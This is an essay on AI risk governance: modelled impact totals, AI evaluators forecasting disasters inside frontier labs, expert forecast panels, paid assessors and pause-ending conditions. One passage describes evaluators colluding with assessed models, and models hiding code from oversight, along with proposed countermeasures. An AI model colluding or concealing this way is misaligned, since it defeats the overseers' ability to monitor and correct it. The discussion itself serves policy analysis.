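Suppose clinics treat 100,000 people for tuberculosis, and a model assumes that treatment saves 40 lives per 100 patients. The donor reports 40,000 lives saved. If many patients stop taking their pills, so treatment saves only 20 lives per 100, the donor still reports 40,000. The reported total looks like a measure of impact, but it changes only with an output, the number of people treated. If the clinics treat twice as many people the next year, the total doubles, even if care gets worse.

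An AI company could make the same mistake by counting the dangerous requests it blocked and multiplying that number by an assumed chance that each would have led to an attack. The result would rise whenever more people sent such requests. To learn whether the blocking helped, the company would have to test the assumed chance, for example by finding out how many blocked users got the same help elsewhere.

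A modelled total is still useful for choosing between programmes. A donor needs some estimate of whether $1 million does more good spent on bed nets or on tuberculosis drugs, and a rough model is better than no estimate. But the total can't be evidence that the chosen programme worked, because the programme's effect was one of the model's assumptions.

### AI forecasters inside the companies

The estimates so far rely on inputs chosen once. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes updating them continuously. A government agency, or an outside body working for it, would build several AI evaluators and give them read-only access to every frontier company's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would independently forecast the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company continued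 as planned. A forecast above a set level would trigger a pause. The company could resume once the forecast risk after a restart had stayed lower for a fixed period.

The questions would have to be as precise as a betting contract. In one of Abaluck's examples, the evaluators would assume that OpenAI releases GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. They would then forecast the chance that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

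Nobody can check such forecasts against past disasters, so Abaluck would first test the evaluators on things that happen more often, such as release dates, the test scores of unreleased models and small security failures. In Abaluck's June 2026 analysis, the best models had become about as accurate as the median member of the public but were still less accurate than superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Abaluck would have superforecasters supplement the evaluators' forecasts until the evaluators caught up.

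Forecasts of frequent events can show whether the evaluators handle small probabilities well. If they make 1,000 separate forecasts of 1 percent, about ten of the events should happen. If only one does, the evaluators are probably overestimating the risk, and if forty do, they are greatly underestimating it. But an evaluator that is good at predicting small security failures might still be bad at predicting the loss of human control, which would have different causes.

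Pauses also make the forecasts harder to check. If a high forecast stops a release, nobody finds out whether the release would have led to disaster. Only forecasts low enough to let a release go ahead get tested. A company whose releases had been delayed for months could then say that the evaluators had repeatedly raised false alarms, and nobody could prove otherwise.

Evaluators might also collude with the models they assess, or companies might hide information from the evaluators. Abaluck suggests using evaluators from different developers, keeping their identities secret from the companies, and raising an alert if an evaluator and a company's model communicate. Companies that hid important information could lose permission to train frontier models. Abaluck doubts that anyone can completely prevent models from hiding code on their own, and wants the evaluators to allow for this in their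 forecasts. If they do, the forecast risk should rise as concealment improves, even though fewer incidents would be counted and the risk would appear to be falling.

### What a fall in expert forecasts would mean

Experts already give probabilities of catastrophe, but they disagree very widely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about it. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for the sources of their disagreement.

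| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

The final medians still differed by a factor of more than 160, even though each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Many participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. The groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

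The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. The sceptics mostly wanted real demonstrations of danger, while the concerned group cared more about progress in making AI follow human intentions, so evidence that reassured one group might not reassure the other.

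Those forecasts are more than three years old and predate most of the systems this debate is about. The Institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts repeatedly. Its results could show whether the median forecast is falling, but the median can fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

Changes in who takes part can move the median forecast more than changes in what people think. Suppose all 11 sceptics in the 2023 project had said 0.12 percent and all 11 concerned participants had said 20 percent. The group's median would have been about 10 percent. If one concerned participant had dropped out, it would have been 0.12 percent, more than eighty times lower, even though no one had changed their mind. Asking the same people again avoids part of this problem, provided that few of them drop out.

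A fixed end date also makes forecasts fall over time. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 0.3 percent a year, the chance of one between 2026 and 2100 is 19.9 percent. Ten years later, the chance for the remaining 64 years is 17.5 percent, even though the yearly risk is the same. Asking forecasters about the next ten years each time would remove this effect.

A harder problem is that experts may lower their forecasts because they have learned that they were too worried before. That is good news, but it does not mean that the risk has fallen. Asking experts to estimate last year's risk again, using what they know now, could separate the two. For example, a panel might put the risk over the next ten years at 10 percent in 2026 and at 6 percent in 2027, but then use the new evidence to revise its 2026 estimate to 5 percent. The panel is less worried than it was in 2026, yet it now thinks that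 the risk has risen from 5 to 6 percent. Testers make the same kind of comparison when they attack last year's AI model again with this year's tools.

A fall in the median would be fairly good evidence of lower risk if the same experts took part, the forecasts covered the same length of time, and the experts' revised estimate for the earlier year was higher than their estimate for the current one. The evidence would be stronger if sceptics and concerned experts both reported a fall, since they would probably have different reasons. The forecasts would still be opinions, though, and people who read the same news and talk to each other can make the same mistakes.

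### Who would assess a company, and who would pay

Under the AI Futures Project's cap, the government would require several independent assessors to examine each company. The assessors would have the same access as an employee and estimate the risk for a specific future period. A weighted average would combine their estimates. Some companies already let METR inspect them, but METR's risk report gives no numerical estimate.

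The assessors would first have to agree on what counts as a takeover. The group mentions early signs, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's data centre, and late ones, such as a billion deaths. The early signs are more useful because governments could still act. But they are more likely to occur, so an assessor who used them would report a higher risk for the same company.

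The choice of assessors could decide the result. Suppose three of them put a company's monthly risk at 0.01, 0.5 and 4 percent, a narrower range than in the 2023 project. The average is 1.5 percent, which is over a cap of 1 percent. If the government replaces the most worried assessor with another who says 0.5 percent, the average falls to about 0.34 percent and the company can continue. Using the median would limit the effect of one extreme estimate, even if that assessor had noticed a danger the others missed.

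A company has much to gain from a low estimate. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find that their AI isn't risky, and doubts that an institution could easily withstand this pressure. It also worries that governments could use the assessments to punish a company they dislike. Nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased, whereas misuse of computing power is easier to show. A poor system of assessments could also crowd out rules that are harder to game.

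If companies hired and paid their assessors, the assessors would have the same conflict of interest as the governments that earned money from their own vaccination counts. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in Gujarat, India, had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported that a factory met the limit when it did not. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited polluted less.

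A regulator could copy the random assignment and central payment for AI, but not the repeat measurements, because no instrument measures the true risk. It could only ask a second team to examine the same company without seeing the first team's estimate. If the two estimates agreed, that would show reliability but not validity. The regulator should avoid paying assessors more when their forecasts turn out to be right. In most months there will be no catastrophe, so an assessor who always said "almost zero" would nearly always earn the extra pay.

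Even honest assessments of each company could miss a rise in total risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a rival six months behind it. In the model, if the rival keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling in the leading country lowers the risk from that country's own AI but raises the risk worldwide. This is because the ceiling slows the leader late in development, when the rival can catch up at a highly dangerous stage. Assessors would therefore also have to estimate how a domestic ceiling affects developers abroad.

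### What would justify ending a pause

A pause needs a condition for ending it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None specified what would show that its purpose had been achieved and the whole agreement could end. Most dealt with how a country could withdraw early.

Finke rated possible conditions by how accurately they reflect the risk and how easily everyone could verify them. The table shows three of them.

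| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents have occurred | Medium | High |
| Safety research and society's defences have improved enough | High | Medium |

The rating for incidents seems generous. During a pause, the incidents come from models that already exist, but the decision is about stronger ones. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an incident deliberately.

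Progress in safety research is closer to what matters, but countries would have to agree on how much is enough. Finke considers asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and expects countries to object if the council is more or less cautious than they are. A more specific condition for ending a pause would be that skilled testers can't get harmful answers from a model. Finke describes one system that did fairly well on such a test, in which no single tester succeeded on all ten test cases in about 3,000 hours of attempts. Ending a pause at that point would have been too soon, because when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

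Finke recommends a five-year agreement to limit the computing power used in training, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the countries can't agree on the conditions by then, they can extend the agreement for two years or end it.

Five years may be longer than the agreement can survive. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so each month a country that cheats could catch up with the frozen frontier faster, leaving the others less time to respond. In an example with assumed costs and benefits, Gan finds that a voluntary pause is sustainable for 18.9 months. This rises to 25.5 months if both countries do matching, verifiable safety research, or to 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved instead. Under these assumptions, Finke's organisation would still be far from finishing its work when the countries had to decide whether enough had changed.

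The countries wouldn't have to lift the whole limit at once. Finke imagines a series of gradual increases, which would also be a way to test the assessors. Before each increase, the assessors could predict how the slightly stronger model will behave, how long its safeguards will hold and how quickly its developer will notice a failure. If the model turned out more dangerous than predicted, the countries would have a good reason to delay the next increase.
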